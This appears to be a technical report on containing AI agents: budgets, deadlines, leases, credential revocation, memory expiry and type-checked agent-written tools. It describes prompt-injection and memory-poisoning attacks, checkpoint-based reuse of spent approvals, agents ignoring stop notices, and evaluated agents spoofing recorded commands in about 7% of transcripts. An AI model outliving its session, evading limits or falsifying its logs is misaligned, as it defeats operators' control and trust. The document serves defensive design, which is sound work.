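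A step becomes available only when the host has certified the steps it depends on. The host certifies a step by checking the business's own records, such as the order database. It doesn't accept a statement by the agent or a tool that, for example, a refund is complete. The host then replaces the finished step's conversation with a short set of facts for the next step, so that planted text can't stay in the context for the whole job. It assembles these facts by fixed rules, without a model call.

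Each step receives its ordinary budget once. To choose the amount, Chen and colleagues run similar tasks without an attack and work out how much credit each step needed. A step needs slightly more than it spends, because the host must be able to reserve the full amount for the last call. For example, three of the calls in the earlier worked ledger each reserve 38,000 tokens and use 31,500, so together they use 94,500. But the step has already spent 63,000 before the third call, and the host must reserve another 38,000, so the step needs 101,000.

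From these figures the host derives a reference amount near the top of the normal range. It uses the 95th percentile of past demand and then corrects it by checking predictions against tasks left out of the calculation. The step's budget is

*1.02 × the larger of (reference amount, first call's reservation)*,

rounded up. If the reference amount is 101,000 tokens, the step gets 103,020. If that doesn't fit under the step's own ceiling or within the job's unallocated tokens, the host suspends ordinary work instead of granting a smaller sum. It records the grant permanently under the step's identity. Retrying the step, restarting the agent, replanning the work or giving the agent a new name doesn't produce another.

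A step that runs out may still deserve another chance, so the host sets aside 10% of the job's tokens as a recovery pool at the start. At any moment,

*total = spent + reserved + held by steps + unallocated + recovery pool*.

Out of a million tokens, 900,000 are for ordinary work and 100,000 go into a recovery pool that all the steps share. The whole job gets at most three recovery attempts, including failed ones. Tokens reserved for a recovery but not used go back to the pool. Nothing else refills it, and recovery doesn't extend the job's deadline.

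The host considers recovery when a step has used up its budget, a temporary fault such as a timeout has occurred, or it detects a pattern such as repeated identical calls without progress. It first suspends ordinary work, accounts for every open call and checks which outside actions took effect. It keeps successful actions and doesn't repeat any whose outcome it can't establish. Then it gives the agent a new context built from verified records, without the suspect material.

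Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers of airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. The comparison agent had the same graph of steps but no certificates, budgets or recovery. The first attack added 128 KiB of repetitive text to the context up to four times. The second put 64 to 512 KiB of repetitive text into one tool result. The third faked up to four timeouts, each with an instruction to try again. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at each attack's highest strength.

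| Condition | Average tokens per task, without → with the defence | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 → 179,800 | 76% → 76% |
| Repeated additions to the context | 274,700 → 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Faked timeouts | 218,300 → 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The defence worked best against the large tool result, where it cut token use by 77%. Without an attack, it added almost no overhead. It reduced token use about as much with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but under the strongest attacks of all three kinds, that model completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it.

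The defence did worst against the context attack, where it saved 22.5% of the tokens but about 18 fewer tasks out of 127 succeeded. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives about 482,000 per completed task without the defence and 495,000 with it. The operator's total token use was therefore lower and more predictable, but each completed task took slightly more tokens. For the faked timeouts, the defence reduced tokens per completed task from about 508,000 to 432,000.

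Averaged over all strengths of each attack, switching off recovery reduced task success from 58% to 21% for the context attack, from 64% to 23% for the large results and from 55% to 31% for the timeouts. The one-time budgets alone would thus have stopped most of the attacked jobs. The agents used only 19% to 39% of the money in the recovery pool.

The system also limits the size of tool results and shortens the context between steps. The experiments don't test these parts separately, and either may explain much of the saving. Chen and colleagues didn't test a single budget for the whole job with reservations before each call, which is far simpler to build. Such a budget would cap the bill equally well, but it probably wouldn't prevent one poisoned step from using up the money for all the others.

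All of this depends on a trusted host and a gateway that nobody can bypass and that alone has the credentials. The provider must respect the output maximum and report usage honestly. If a charge exceeds its reservation, the gateway ends the job, and the guarantee no longer applies to that job. The host also needs reliable access to the records it uses to certify a step.

The design suits work that an operator repeats often, because someone has to write the graph and the completion tests, and the budget calculation needs at least 19 past tasks of the same kind with the paper's settings. A company that upgrades libraries every week could meet these requirements. For a single unusual job, one total budget and a small recovery pool under the same rules would be more sensible.

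### One budget on several servers

Large services run the same agent software on several servers. If two servers each keep their own count of spending for a $2.00 job, the agent can spend $4.00. An agent on a single machine can also overspend if the count is kept only in memory, because a restart erases it. Docker's shared agent budgets, for example, reset on restart. The count therefore has to be in durable storage that every server uses.

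Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, proposes a protocol for this. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, but it is not a standard and the IETF has not endorsed it. The version of 9 September 2026 expires on 13 March 2027.

The protocol combines a signed receipt with a shared store that records reservations and spending. The receipt states who may spend, on what, how much, in which unit and until when. In the draft's example, a purchasing agent has $2,500 for one day. The receipt and the store are both necessary because an agent can show the same receipt to ten servers and the signature will be valid every time, but only the store shows how much money is left.

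Schrock requires every server that can spend, lend or cancel any part of a budget to use the same store, which must make each change atomically. A server's own record of past spending doesn't count as the total. If an operator can't meet these requirements, the receipt must name a single server, or the operator must describe the limit as applying to each server separately.

The operator can also enforce a total without checking a central store before every call, by treating the servers as children and lending each a fixed part of the budget, say $1.00 to each of two. The servers can then work independently, but one may run out while the other has money left. A central store avoids this, but it adds a short delay to each call, and all work halts when the store is down.

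Delegation in the draft transfers money rather than copying it. The parent's account must pay for the child's receipt before the store registers the child, and the child's limits on purpose and time can't be looser than the parent's. Like the ledger in the previous section, the store detects repeated requests, and it charges for an action whose outcome nobody can establish.

Each receipt records whether cancelling a budget also affects descendants. In "direct" mode, cancelling the parent's budget leaves its registered children with the money they have already received. To stop a whole team with one command, an operator needs "cascade" mode, which blocks new spending by every descendant. For emergencies, the draft adds an optional freeze that the store checks again just before an action leaves the system, because a server relying on a status it looked up a minute ago could let one more payment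 through.

### Limits that a process can only lower

Operating systems have long had limits that a program can tighten but not loosen. On Unix, each process has a soft and a hard limit on resources such as processor time and file size. A process can raise its soft limit up to the hard limit, and it can lower the hard limit, but only a process with special privileges can raise a hard limit.

OpenBSD, a security-focused version of Unix, applies the same idea to permissions. A program calls `pledge` to give up groups of operations it no longer needs, such as opening network connections. Later calls can only give up more. If the program attempts something it has given up, the operating system normally kills it.

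Both mechanisms leave a gap when an agent starts other processes. A Unix process that starts another gives it a copy of its own limits, so with a limit of 60 seconds of processor time, a process and three children can use 240 seconds in total. This is the same mistake as in the $8.00 example. KeyKOS avoided it with meters that drew on one another. With `pledge`, a program that may start other programs must also set restrictions for them, because a newly started program otherwise begins with none. So even a budget that the agent can't raise needs the conservation rule, applied to anything the agent can start.

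### Who may raise a budget

A parent agent may give a sub-agent more budget if the parent has some to spare, since this doesn't change the total. Only a person, or a rule that a person set in advance, should raise the total. L3M lets a person set the first agent's fuel, while Bounded Autonomy is stricter and fixes the job's total before the job starts.

Suppose one of the three children in the $2.00 job needs another $0.30. It asks the parent first. The parent has only $0.05 free, so it can either wait for another child to finish and return part of its loan, or ask for a larger total. If a person agrees to add $0.30, the host raises the job's budget to $2.30 and the child's loan to $0.80. Any agents between the top of the job and the child need the same increase, because every account above the child must cover what the child can spend. L3M's proof about delegated grants doesn't apply to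 increases made by a person, so the host needs to check them itself.

The agent should be able to request a budget increase but not approve it. It supplies the amount and a reason, and the host adds the figures from the ledger, including what the job has spent, what it has lent and how many increases it has already had. A hijacked agent can write a persuasive reason, so the person deciding needs at least these figures from a source the agent can't influence.

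A request for money could be reviewed the way L3M reviews risky calls, though Eisenach and colleagues describe that procedure for actions the runtime can't undo. A second AI model examines the call, and the agent can withdraw it, choose a safer alternative or defend it. If they still disagree, a person sees the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict. When nobody is present, L3M rejects the call by default.

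The approval must also apply to one exact change. Schrock requires the authorisation for a new receipt to include a hash that covers the receipt's amount, purpose and expiry, and lets the system use it only once. He also warns against treating the agent's valid signature as evidence that a person has looked at anything. For the $0.30 increase, the person would use a command that no agent can run to approve a record of the job, the child, the sum and the expiry time. The host would apply the increase only once, even if the approval message arrived twice or the host restarted in between.

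## Ending the agent and its memory on time

An idle agent spends nothing, so a budget doesn't stop it, and it keeps its access for as long as it runs. The upgrade job therefore also has a 30-minute lifetime cap. The host has to apply that cap to the agent, everything the agent has started and everything it has stored.

### Deadlines and leases

When the job starts, the host saves a deadline 30 minutes ahead by its own clock. A process outside the sandbox ends the job at that time. The agent can't reach the saved deadline, the clock or that process. Because the host saves a fixed time and not a countdown, a restart doesn't give the agent another 30 minutes.

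The watching process may crash, or lose contact with the agent's machine. A lease, which is a permission that lapses unless the host renews it, covers this case. Suppose the gateway accepts the agent's calls only under a 60-second lease, which the watching process renews every 15 seconds. If that process crashes at minute 12, the agent loses its access by minute 13, although nobody has ordered it to stop. The machine that runs the sandbox can follow the same rule and destroy the sandbox when the lease lapses. Each renewal sets

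*lease end = the earlier of (now + 60 seconds, job deadline)*,

so no lease outlasts the job. A shorter lease would cut the agent off sooner, but brief network faults would then stop more honest jobs.

The gateway has to check the lease when each request arrives, because a cloud provider may pause a virtual machine just as a program is about to send a request. The program will then send it when the machine resumes, perhaps an hour later. To catch these requests, the host gives each run a number, and the gateway refuses any request from a run that has ended. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call this kind of barrier a fence.

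The host should run the whole job inside one container or virtual machine and destroy it to end the job, because a test or shell command can leave a background program running after the agent's main process ends. Zhang describes Agent libOS, in which a supervisor on the host takes control of the whole process tree before any tool code written by the agent starts.

A timeout inside the agent framework is weaker. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks with small scripted programs and no model. In several of them, a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. Often the tool was running in a separate thread (a strand of work inside the program), and the framework stopped waiting for the thread without stopping it. One framework avoids misleading timeout reports by refusing to put a timeout on a tool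 it can't cancel. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that refuses actions from a cancelled run. The gate added about a millisecond per write, but it works only if every action passes through it.

### Elapsed time, working time and steps

As of late November 2026, UK AISI's *Setting Limits* documents limits that an operator can set on a run's elapsed time, working time or number of model calls ("turns") in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models. Working time excludes waits, such as for a person's approval or for a busy model service.

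| Measure | What it limits well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Access that an idle agent would otherwise keep | Damage done quickly. It also stops honest agents that spent their time waiting |
| Working time | Effort in jobs that often wait for people or services | Idle agents that still have access, and background programs that run during a wait |
| Steps | Loops made of many small steps | A step that never finishes, or one that deletes 200 workloads |

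UK AISI warns that a job can run much longer than its limit on working time, and advises operators to always limit elapsed time too. One of its examples allows 10 minutes of work within 30 minutes of elapsed time. Another gives each shell command three minutes, so that one stuck command can't use up all of the run's time.

Elapsed time should be the hard limit, because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that the agent stops. But a timer in the same program as the agent may stop it too late. Inspect's time limit on a block of code takes effect only when the code next pauses, for instance to wait for a reply, so a calculation that never pauses would run past it. A process outside the program can enforce the limit without waiting for the code to pause.

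In the upgrade job, it would be sensible to give `run_tests` five minutes per call. The host can then treat time as it treats money and reserve the most a call can take. If *t* is the current time, *d* the longest the call can last and *D* the deadline, the host allows the call only when

*t + d ≤ D*.

At minute 26 it would refuse another test run. This check matters more than the timer for an action that does damage if it stops halfway, such as changing the structure of a database.

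### What can outlive the process

In an example from Zhu and Wang, the host cancels a task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the agent has already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. A remote worker later picks up the message and turns the reservation into a real action. All three of the host's checks give correct results, but none of them covers the queue.

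The host therefore has to tie each thing that can survive the process to the same deadline:

| What can survive | How to end it with the job |
|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Give each a deadline no later than its parent's, and stop the deepest first |
| Timers and scheduled wake-ups | Keep the schedule on the host, and delete the job's entries at the end |
| Queued messages, and webhooks (addresses that another service calls when something happens) | Attach the run's number, and refuse them on arrival once the run has ended |
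| Cloud jobs and servers | Start them through a host tool that records their identity and sets a maximum running time with the cloud provider |
| Credentials | Issue them for this run only, and delete them when it ends |
| Open sessions with other services | Route them through the proxy, which closes them |
| Approvals that the agent hasn't used yet | Cancel them, and check authority again just before any action |

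The host can do this only for things it knows about. It has no list of the cloud jobs an agent starts from a shell, which is another reason to offer a narrow tool instead.

A task may keep running after an outside service is asked to cancel it. *Airlock* (2026) compares the rules of several agent systems. In the July 2026 version of MCP, the service that receives a cancellation may ignore it. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, the service only has to attempt the cancellation. A fence at the service, which makes the service reject actions from a stopped job, is stronger. In scripted tests without real services, Zhu and Wang scheduled an action and then stopped the job. The action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the job's authority centrally. It failed in both runs that added a fence at the service.

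Many services don't offer a fence. If such a service also has no expiry, no receipts and no way to query what it has accepted, the host can't confirm that a job there has ended. An operator who needs a guaranteed end should keep these services off the tool list.

A system can also stop too much. If two jobs share a remote worker, deleting it when one job ends breaks the other. Zhu and Wang let the worker continue only if the second job's authority is sufficient by itself and the system has first recorded that the worker now relies on that authority alone.

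### Credentials for one run

Long-lived keys are the most dangerous thing an agent can leave behind, since anyone who has copied one can use it months later. Harness (2026), a company that sells software for building and releasing programs, says it gives its agents temporary tokens instead. When an agent's step starts, the platform creates a token with only the permissions the step needs. It refuses to create the token if the person who triggered the run lacks any of those permissions. When the run ends, the platform deletes every token the run produced.

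Deleting a token can fail, for example if the platform crashes first, so the token's expiry date is the backup. Harness caps a token's life at a day, so a token that escaped deletion after a 30-minute job could work for another 23 and a half hours. A host with a credential proxy can set the agent's session token to expire at the job's deadline. Cloud credentials often have fixed minimum lifetimes, so they may last a little longer, but the agent never has them.

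Revoking a token also doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. The agent may have used it to obtain a second token or to start a job that no longer checks the first token. The host has to record these tokens and jobs when it creates them, as it does with loans to sub-agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds almost no work on retiring an agent's tokens once the agent's authority has lapsed.

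### The stopping sequence

An abrupt stop at minute 30 would be safe but wasteful, because the agent might have 29 minutes of useful work that nobody sees. The host can run the end of the upgrade job like this:

1. At minute 24, it warns the agent that ordinary work ends in three minutes.
2. At minute 27, it refuses every tool except `push_branch` and `open_pull_request`. The agent can use the money set aside for its last call to describe what is missing.
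3. At minute 30, it marks the run as ended, so the gateway refuses all further calls, and deletes the run's credentials.
4. It stops any sub-agents and tells the remaining processes to exit. Ten seconds later it kills whatever is still running, copies out the changed files and destroys the sandbox.
5. It checks the open calls and writes a report of finished, unfinished and uncertain actions.

The host withdraws access before it kills the process, because a process that still had access could use its last ten seconds to start work elsewhere. The host also copies the files itself, so partial work survives even if the agent ignored the warning. The copy is only for a person to inspect, since the agent may have left something harmful in it.

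The runtime has to reserve part of the job's total time and money for saving work. An example in UK AISI's documentation runs a summary outside the token limit. This is convenient in a test, but in a runtime with hard limits it would leave one call without a limit.

In the final report, the host must not count a missing reply as success. Zhu and Wang use three results: the old authority can no longer cause anything, something is still live, or nobody can tell. A timeout never turns the second or third result into the first. If GitHub doesn't answer when the host asks about the pull request, the report should list the pull request as uncertain.

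Ending the job does not require the agent's agreement. The gateway stops accepting the agent's calls and the host destroys its sandbox, however the model replies to the warning. If the agent argues or ignores the warning, it only loses the chance to clean up first.

A runtime can't guarantee that an agent ends on time if it relies on the agent to call a "finish" tool or act on a notice. In L3M, the agent writes small programs that can decide how to handle incoming events, including deadlines, and they can choose to ignore an event. Eisenach and colleagues have the runtime check each such decision before carrying it out, but a runtime still shouldn't rely on a notice that the agent might ignore to end a job.

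The warning also gives a hijacked agent six minutes to do whatever harm its grant allows. If the host is stopping a job because it suspects a hijack, it should skip the first two steps.

### False memories that outlast the job

An agent's memory takes three forms. Its context disappears with the process unless the runtime has saved it. Its workspace, the files in the sandbox, lasts until the host destroys the sandbox. Many agents also write to a store that survives the job, usually a database of facts and summaries that later jobs search. An agent that reads planted text during one job and saves it to that store can act on it long after the job ends.

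Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how long one planted instruction keeps working. They chained office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into 155 sequences. Each task had a new context, but the tasks in a sequence shared a memory. A tool result in one early task contained the instruction. The attacker did nothing afterwards, so the instruction could reach later tasks only through memory. The table shows how often an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacker's goal in later tasks. The arrows compare ordinary wording with wording that another model refined against that memory system.

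| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once | Later tasks affected, with a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% | 5.3% |

For the last column, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, which competed with the planted text when the agent searched. Those sequences also mixed all four kinds of task, so the column isn't directly comparable with the others. With Memora, the attack's success rate per task was low, but it succeeded at least once in 45% of these sequences.

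The differences between systems come mainly from what they retrieve. Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time, but its searches return short facts about relations, and these often left out the instruction. Letta keeps some material permanently in the agent's context. In sequences of up to 60 tasks without the long history, its rate stayed near 15%, while the other four systems' rates fell with distance.

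*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates for fabricated memories about a user. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases. When an assistant later retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The MemoryDojo rates, also counting only cases where the assistant retrieved the memory, were 14% to 24% with ordinary wording and 29% to 64% with refined wording.

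An expiry date limits how long such a memory can affect the agent, but a distant date gives little protection. In most of the MemoryDojo systems, the effect was strongest in the first ten tasks, which a busy agent may finish in a day, so a 30-day expiry would come much too late. Starting each unrelated job with an empty memory is safer, and the upgrade job needs no memories from earlier jobs.

### Expiry dates that copies inherit

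When an operator wants a lasting store, the host should set an expiry date as it writes each entry. The same date must apply to everything the model later derives from that entry. Suppose a note expires after 30 days, and on day 29 the agent retrieves it and writes a summary that repeats it. If the summary gets its own 30 days, the content lasts until day 59, and the next summary can extend it again.

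The host can prevent it with one rule:

*expiry(new entry) = the earliest expiry among everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry*.

In the example, the summary expires with the note on day 30. Text planted in memory spreads the same way, through copies the agent makes in later tasks. With A-MEM and refined wording, 63% of the searches that brought the planted instruction back returned such a copy, with or without the original.

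The rule has to cover embeddings, caches and checkpoints as well as text. An embedding, a list of numbers that lets software search text by meaning, can reveal much of the original wording, and caches and checkpoints hold copies too. *PLACEMEM* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that learns a corrected refund policy. Replacing the old sentence leaves in place the summaries, graph links and cached computations that came from it.

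In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how much survives an ordinary deletion. They planted 71 made-up secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote summaries and facts from the conversations and copied 60 of the secrets word for word. The researchers then deleted the 71 original messages and searched everything left on the system, as a thief with the files and current keys could. They recovered 70 secrets in whole or in part. When they gave each entry its own encryption key and destroyed the keys of the deleted messages, they still recovered 67, because the model's copies had their own keys.

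Linera encrypts each summary or fact with a key computed from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying one message's key therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them. The test recovered none of the 71 secrets. A host could destroy keys in the same way on the expiry date. Linera can't remove a secret that the user repeated in another message or that somebody had already copied out.

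Logs need separate treatment because the host has to keep a record of what the agent did. Agent libOS can reduce a stored exchange from full text to a summary and later to a hash, while keeping a record that the call took place and how it ended. In L3M, retiring an agent deletes its grant and working folder, and a later step deletes its mail and its copy of the prompt. Neither step deletes the agent's log, so an operator who wants the log's content removed has to arrange that separately.

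In a memory product, deleting an entry may not erase its content. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer, and found that version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes a design in which deletion only hides an entry from searches and keeps its content for inspection. *Many Steps into One* (2026) covers stores of reusable routines. Some of these stores give each routine a time to live or remove routines that agents rarely use, but many never remove any.

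An expiry setting may cover only the memory entry itself. To check whether copies remain, an operator can store an invented fact, let the agent summarise it, wait for the expiry date and then search the database, the index, the history and the backups for it.

### What agents lose when they forget

Inherited expiry deletes more than the operator might expect. If each past message has a probability *p* of deletion, a summary written from *f* messages survives with probability

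*(1 − p)<sup>f</sup>*.

A summary is lost if any message it draws on is deleted. If 1% of messages are deleted, a summary that draws on 100 messages therefore has a 37% chance of surviving, compared with 96% for one that draws on four. Ameur and colleagues found that this calculation predicted their results well. Deleting 1% of messages removed 73% of what the model had written when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time.

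With whole-session summaries, deleting 1% of messages lowered the agent's score on questions about the conversations (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) from 27.8 to 13.8, and deleting 10% lowered it to 2.0. All the questions relied on messages that had survived, so the agent had lost information it was allowed to keep. Having the model rewrite the lost summaries from the surviving messages raised the score after 1% deletion to 27.9.

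Short notes avoid most of the loss. In a test with a smaller model and 60 questions, notes on four messages at a time scored 24.1 before any deletion and 21.3 after researchers deleted 10% of the messages at random. Whole-session summaries scored 12.9 before any deletion. Expiry removes the oldest messages first, so the losses would differ, but an operator who wants expiry dates should still have the agent write many small notes and keep old summaries out of its context while it writes them.

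### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, which lets a job resume after a crash or return to an earlier point. It can also restore powers the agent has since lost. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that receives a single-use token for a deletion approved by a manager and uses it. An employee then rewinds the agent to a checkpoint from just after the approval, which still contains the token, and directs the agent to use it for something else.

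The same paper tests accidental repeats, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated a completed action in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without checkpoints. In the payment example, the restored agent writes a new reference number, so the payment service treats the repeat as a new payment. An idempotency key prevents this only if the host creates it and keeps it outside the checkpoint.

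On restoring, the host should therefore give the agent only

*grant in the checkpoint ∩ current grant*,

and leave out any single-use permission that the agent has already used. Agent libOS does this when it starts a new agent from a checkpoint. It removes revoked, expired and limited-use permissions, and it takes the new agent's budget out of its parent's. The ledger and the deadline must stay as they are, or a rewind would refund money and time. The host also has to delete expired memories from the restored state before the model reads it.

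Permissions can change again after the restore, so one check at the start isn't enough. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tests agents that are recovering from a failure. A version with fixed checks stopped none of 112 scripted operations whose authority was out of date (expired or revoked, for example), while a version that checked with the host again before each sensitive operation stopped all of them. Legitimate recovery still worked in all 32 cases, 16 of them after the agent fetched fresh information.

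### Carrying lessons forward

The argument for a long memory is strongest when the same agent serves the same people for months. A support agent that forgets a customer's history asks the same questions again, and a coding agent without memory may rediscover the same broken test every week. A full memory store also makes planted text less effective in one respect, because the agent may retrieve other entries instead.

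However, a lasting memory lets one job affect the next outside the limits that apply to each. Old facts also go out of date, and stored secrets can still be stolen. For agents that do separate jobs, these drawbacks usually outweigh the benefit. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that deleting too early also does harm, and recommends making deletions reversible where possible. Reversible deletion conflicts with erasing secrets for good. One workable compromise is to hide an expired entry for a week, during which only a person can restore it, and then destroy it.

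The job's memory ends with the job, but the agent may first propose a few notes for later agents, which a person reviews. This keeps most of the benefit of carrying memory over. L3M already requires a person to publish any prompt changes that other agents will share. The upgrade agent might propose the note "`datelib` 3 rejects dates without a time zone; four tests needed changes." The reviewer of the pull request can check that against the code in a minute.

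An approved note gets a new expiry date, perhaps 90 days away. Only a person should be able to grant this extension or raise a job's total budget. The host stores the exact text that the reviewer approved and its source.

Review will miss some planted notes, because a false preference can look as ordinary as a true one. Notes should therefore record facts about the work. Instructions about where to send data or whom to pay belong in the grant, if anywhere. If a bad note gets through, the next upgrade agent may believe it, but the agent can still push only to the remote named in its job specification.

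## Letting an agent write its own tools without gaining authority

An agent that has worked out a useful procedure can save it as a program instead of a note. Later jobs can then run the program without the model reasoning through each step again. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that the most capable coding agents already write parts of their own harness code and settings.

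Designers disagree about whether a runtime should let an agent write its own tools. Some forbid agents from changing their own tools, prompts or code at all, while others allow new tools but limit them to the powers the agent already has.

### The case for a ban, and its price

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) takes a strict position on skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with tools, that an agent loads when a task needs them. Once an agent has loaded a skill, the skill may not change for the rest of the session. If the agent tries to edit it by any route, a person must approve or reject the edit, and the runtime logs the decision with hashes of the old and new versions. An approved edit produces a new skill, which must pass verification before the next session. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite a verified skill after loading it, and the "verified" label would cover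 text that nobody had checked.

*EvoAgent* (2026) describes a system that is nearly as strict. Its agents can read skills and propose new ones but cannot write them directly, and the tool code stays fixed. The host should require the user to confirm a new skill. In the first open-source release, only the user interface did this, so a request that bypassed the interface could presumably have skipped the confirmation.

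*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that self-improving agents created and reused insecure tools, even when they ran on leading models, and that warnings in the prompt only partly helped. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker who poisons a few training tasks can get an agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks, such as the HTTPS verification that confirms a website is genuine. The rules stay in force during later tasks that contain no attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents that evolve their own tools almost never end up with fewer capabilities.

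Under a ban, the model has to do repetitive work itself. Suppose an agent must count the TODO comments (programmers' notes about unfinished work) in 100 files, and it reads one file per turn. If each file adds 1,000 tokens to the context, and the model rereads the context every turn, it reads about five million tokens. At $4 per million, that costs about $20, ten times the upgrade job's budget. A short program could read the same files with no model calls and return one summary.

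Under a ban, somebody has to write that program in advance or approve it later. That is manageable for the upgrade job, which has seven fixed tools and 30 minutes, so a ban is the right choice there. But an agent that works for months will meet many such chores, and reviewers who must approve every small program will soon stop reading them.

A runtime can also sort changes by what they affect. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes Dispach, which lets an agent change some of its settings through a tool but protects six others, including the folders the agent may write to. The tool rejects any new value for five of the six, because it can't always distinguish a narrower value from a wider one. It rejects these changes even when the owner asks for them in the conversation, since the request might come from a stranger. An owner who wants a wider limit edits the settings file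 by hand.

Sorting is harder when the change is a new program, because the host has to work out what the code could do.

### Tokens and effect types in L3M

Amazon's L3M uses the Lean language's type checker to keep an agent from gaining authority through the tools it writes. A type describes the values that code accepts and returns. Before the code runs, the checker rejects it if it doesn't fit its type. In L3M, a tool's type also shows which parts of the outside world the tool can access.

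When an agent starts, L3M reads its grant and creates one token for each kind of access the grant allows. The file token lists the folders the agent may change, the Git token lists the agent's branches and the remotes it may push to, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact. If the grant doesn't allow network access, L3M creates no network token.

Tools act on the world only through effect classes, which are groups of operations such as reading files or fetching web pages. Every operation takes a token as one of its arguments. In simplified form, the type of a web request is

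*fetch: (network token, request) → response or error*.

Code without a network token can't express this call, because the call requires one. A tool's footprint is the list of effect classes it uses. L3M offers the model only tools whose footprints the agent's tokens cover.

Eisenach and colleagues add another check where a tool reaches the operating system. The code there, called a provider, compares each call with the token's scope again. This can catch violations that type checking can't, such as a symbolic link that leads out of a permitted folder.

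All of this fails if a tool can make its own token. Only the module that defines a kind of token can construct one, and a check in every build rejects any other code that tries to. The check also rejects code that writes files or starts processes directly, unless the code is in a module on a short trusted list. It inspects the code after Lean has worked out what each name refers to, so renaming a forbidden function doesn't hide it.

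### One program, from file to tool

Eisenach and colleagues use a tool that counts TODO comments as their example. L3M already has a search tool that can find such comments, so the counter is mainly an illustration.

The agent writes the program and saves it as `agent/programs/todos.lean`. This is an ordinary edit that needs no approval, because the file doesn't do anything yet. The next time the agent starts, L3M checks the file and, if it passes, offers the model a new tool called `Program_todos`.

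The program's type is its permission request. It contains a description, a footprint and the code. The counter's footprint has one entry, `FsReadEffects`, the class for reading files. A person can tell from that entry, without reading the code, that the counter can't change a file or use the network.

L3M makes three checks:

1. **The seal.** The file must consist of a single expression, without local recursion or several other Lean features. L3M checks this form before Lean processes the file in full, because processing Lean source can itself run code. L3M then checks that the program uses only permitted building blocks. It may not use unsafe code, construct a token or rely on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
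2. **The type.** The code may use only the effect classes in its footprint. L3M makes eleven classes available to programs, and the counter asks for one.
3. **The surface.** The footprint must stay within the classes that L3M admits for programs, and the agent's tokens must cover it. Every agent has a token for reading its own files, so the counter passes.

Because the counter only reads, it also runs without review. Now suppose a planted instruction persuades the agent to add something harmful to it:

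| Addition to the counter | What happens |
|---|---|
| It writes a file with Lean's ordinary file functions | The seal check fails, because programs may not use those functions |
| It sends the files to a website, but its footprint lists only file reading | The type check fails |
| It lists network access as well, but the agent has no network token | L3M doesn't offer the tool |
| It lists network access, and the agent may contact that website | L3M admits the tool |

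In the last case, the agent could already read the files and contact the website, so the program gives it no new authority. But it makes the leak easier, because one call now does what previously took many.

A running program receives the agent's tokens but never the grant. It can't call the model or start a shell. It can start child agents, but L3M applies the same checks as when the agent starts a child directly.

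L3M's fuel budget counts model calls, so a program could make thousands of web requests while using only the fuel for the one call that started it. The operator should count requests and bytes where they leave the runtime. Agent libOS does count a generated tool's calls to the runtime.

### What Amazon has proved

The guarantees differ in strength:

| Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proved in Lean | L3M creates a token only for access that the grant confers. An admitted program contains none of the forbidden forms, and every building block it names directly is on the permitted list |
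| Enforced by the build, without a proof | No code can forge a token |
| Argued, and tested | The checks together confine a malicious program |
| Trusted | Lean's kernel and compiler, the providers, six small C files, the Linux kernel, the outside programs that L3M runs, the model provider's interface, and the person who writes the first grant |

The word "directly" matters because the counter may name a permitted library function that calls many others, and the proof doesn't cover how those behave. Eisenach and colleagues also say there is no proof that a malicious Lean file can't affect the host while L3M loads it. The design therefore strongly supports the claim that new tools add no authority, but the claim hasn't been proved for the whole system.

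Proofs give less protection when agents may edit L3M itself. A change that breaks a proved property won't build unless it also weakens the statement of that property. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want somebody other than the agent to hold the specification and the tests. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* likewise recommends that a self-improving harness never control its own permission limits, grading programs or logs.

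The record of what an agent-written tool did also shouldn't come from the tool itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites an investigation in which agents under evaluation shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such spoofing, all of it small-scale. The host should log each operation at the provider, where the agent's code can't alter the entry.

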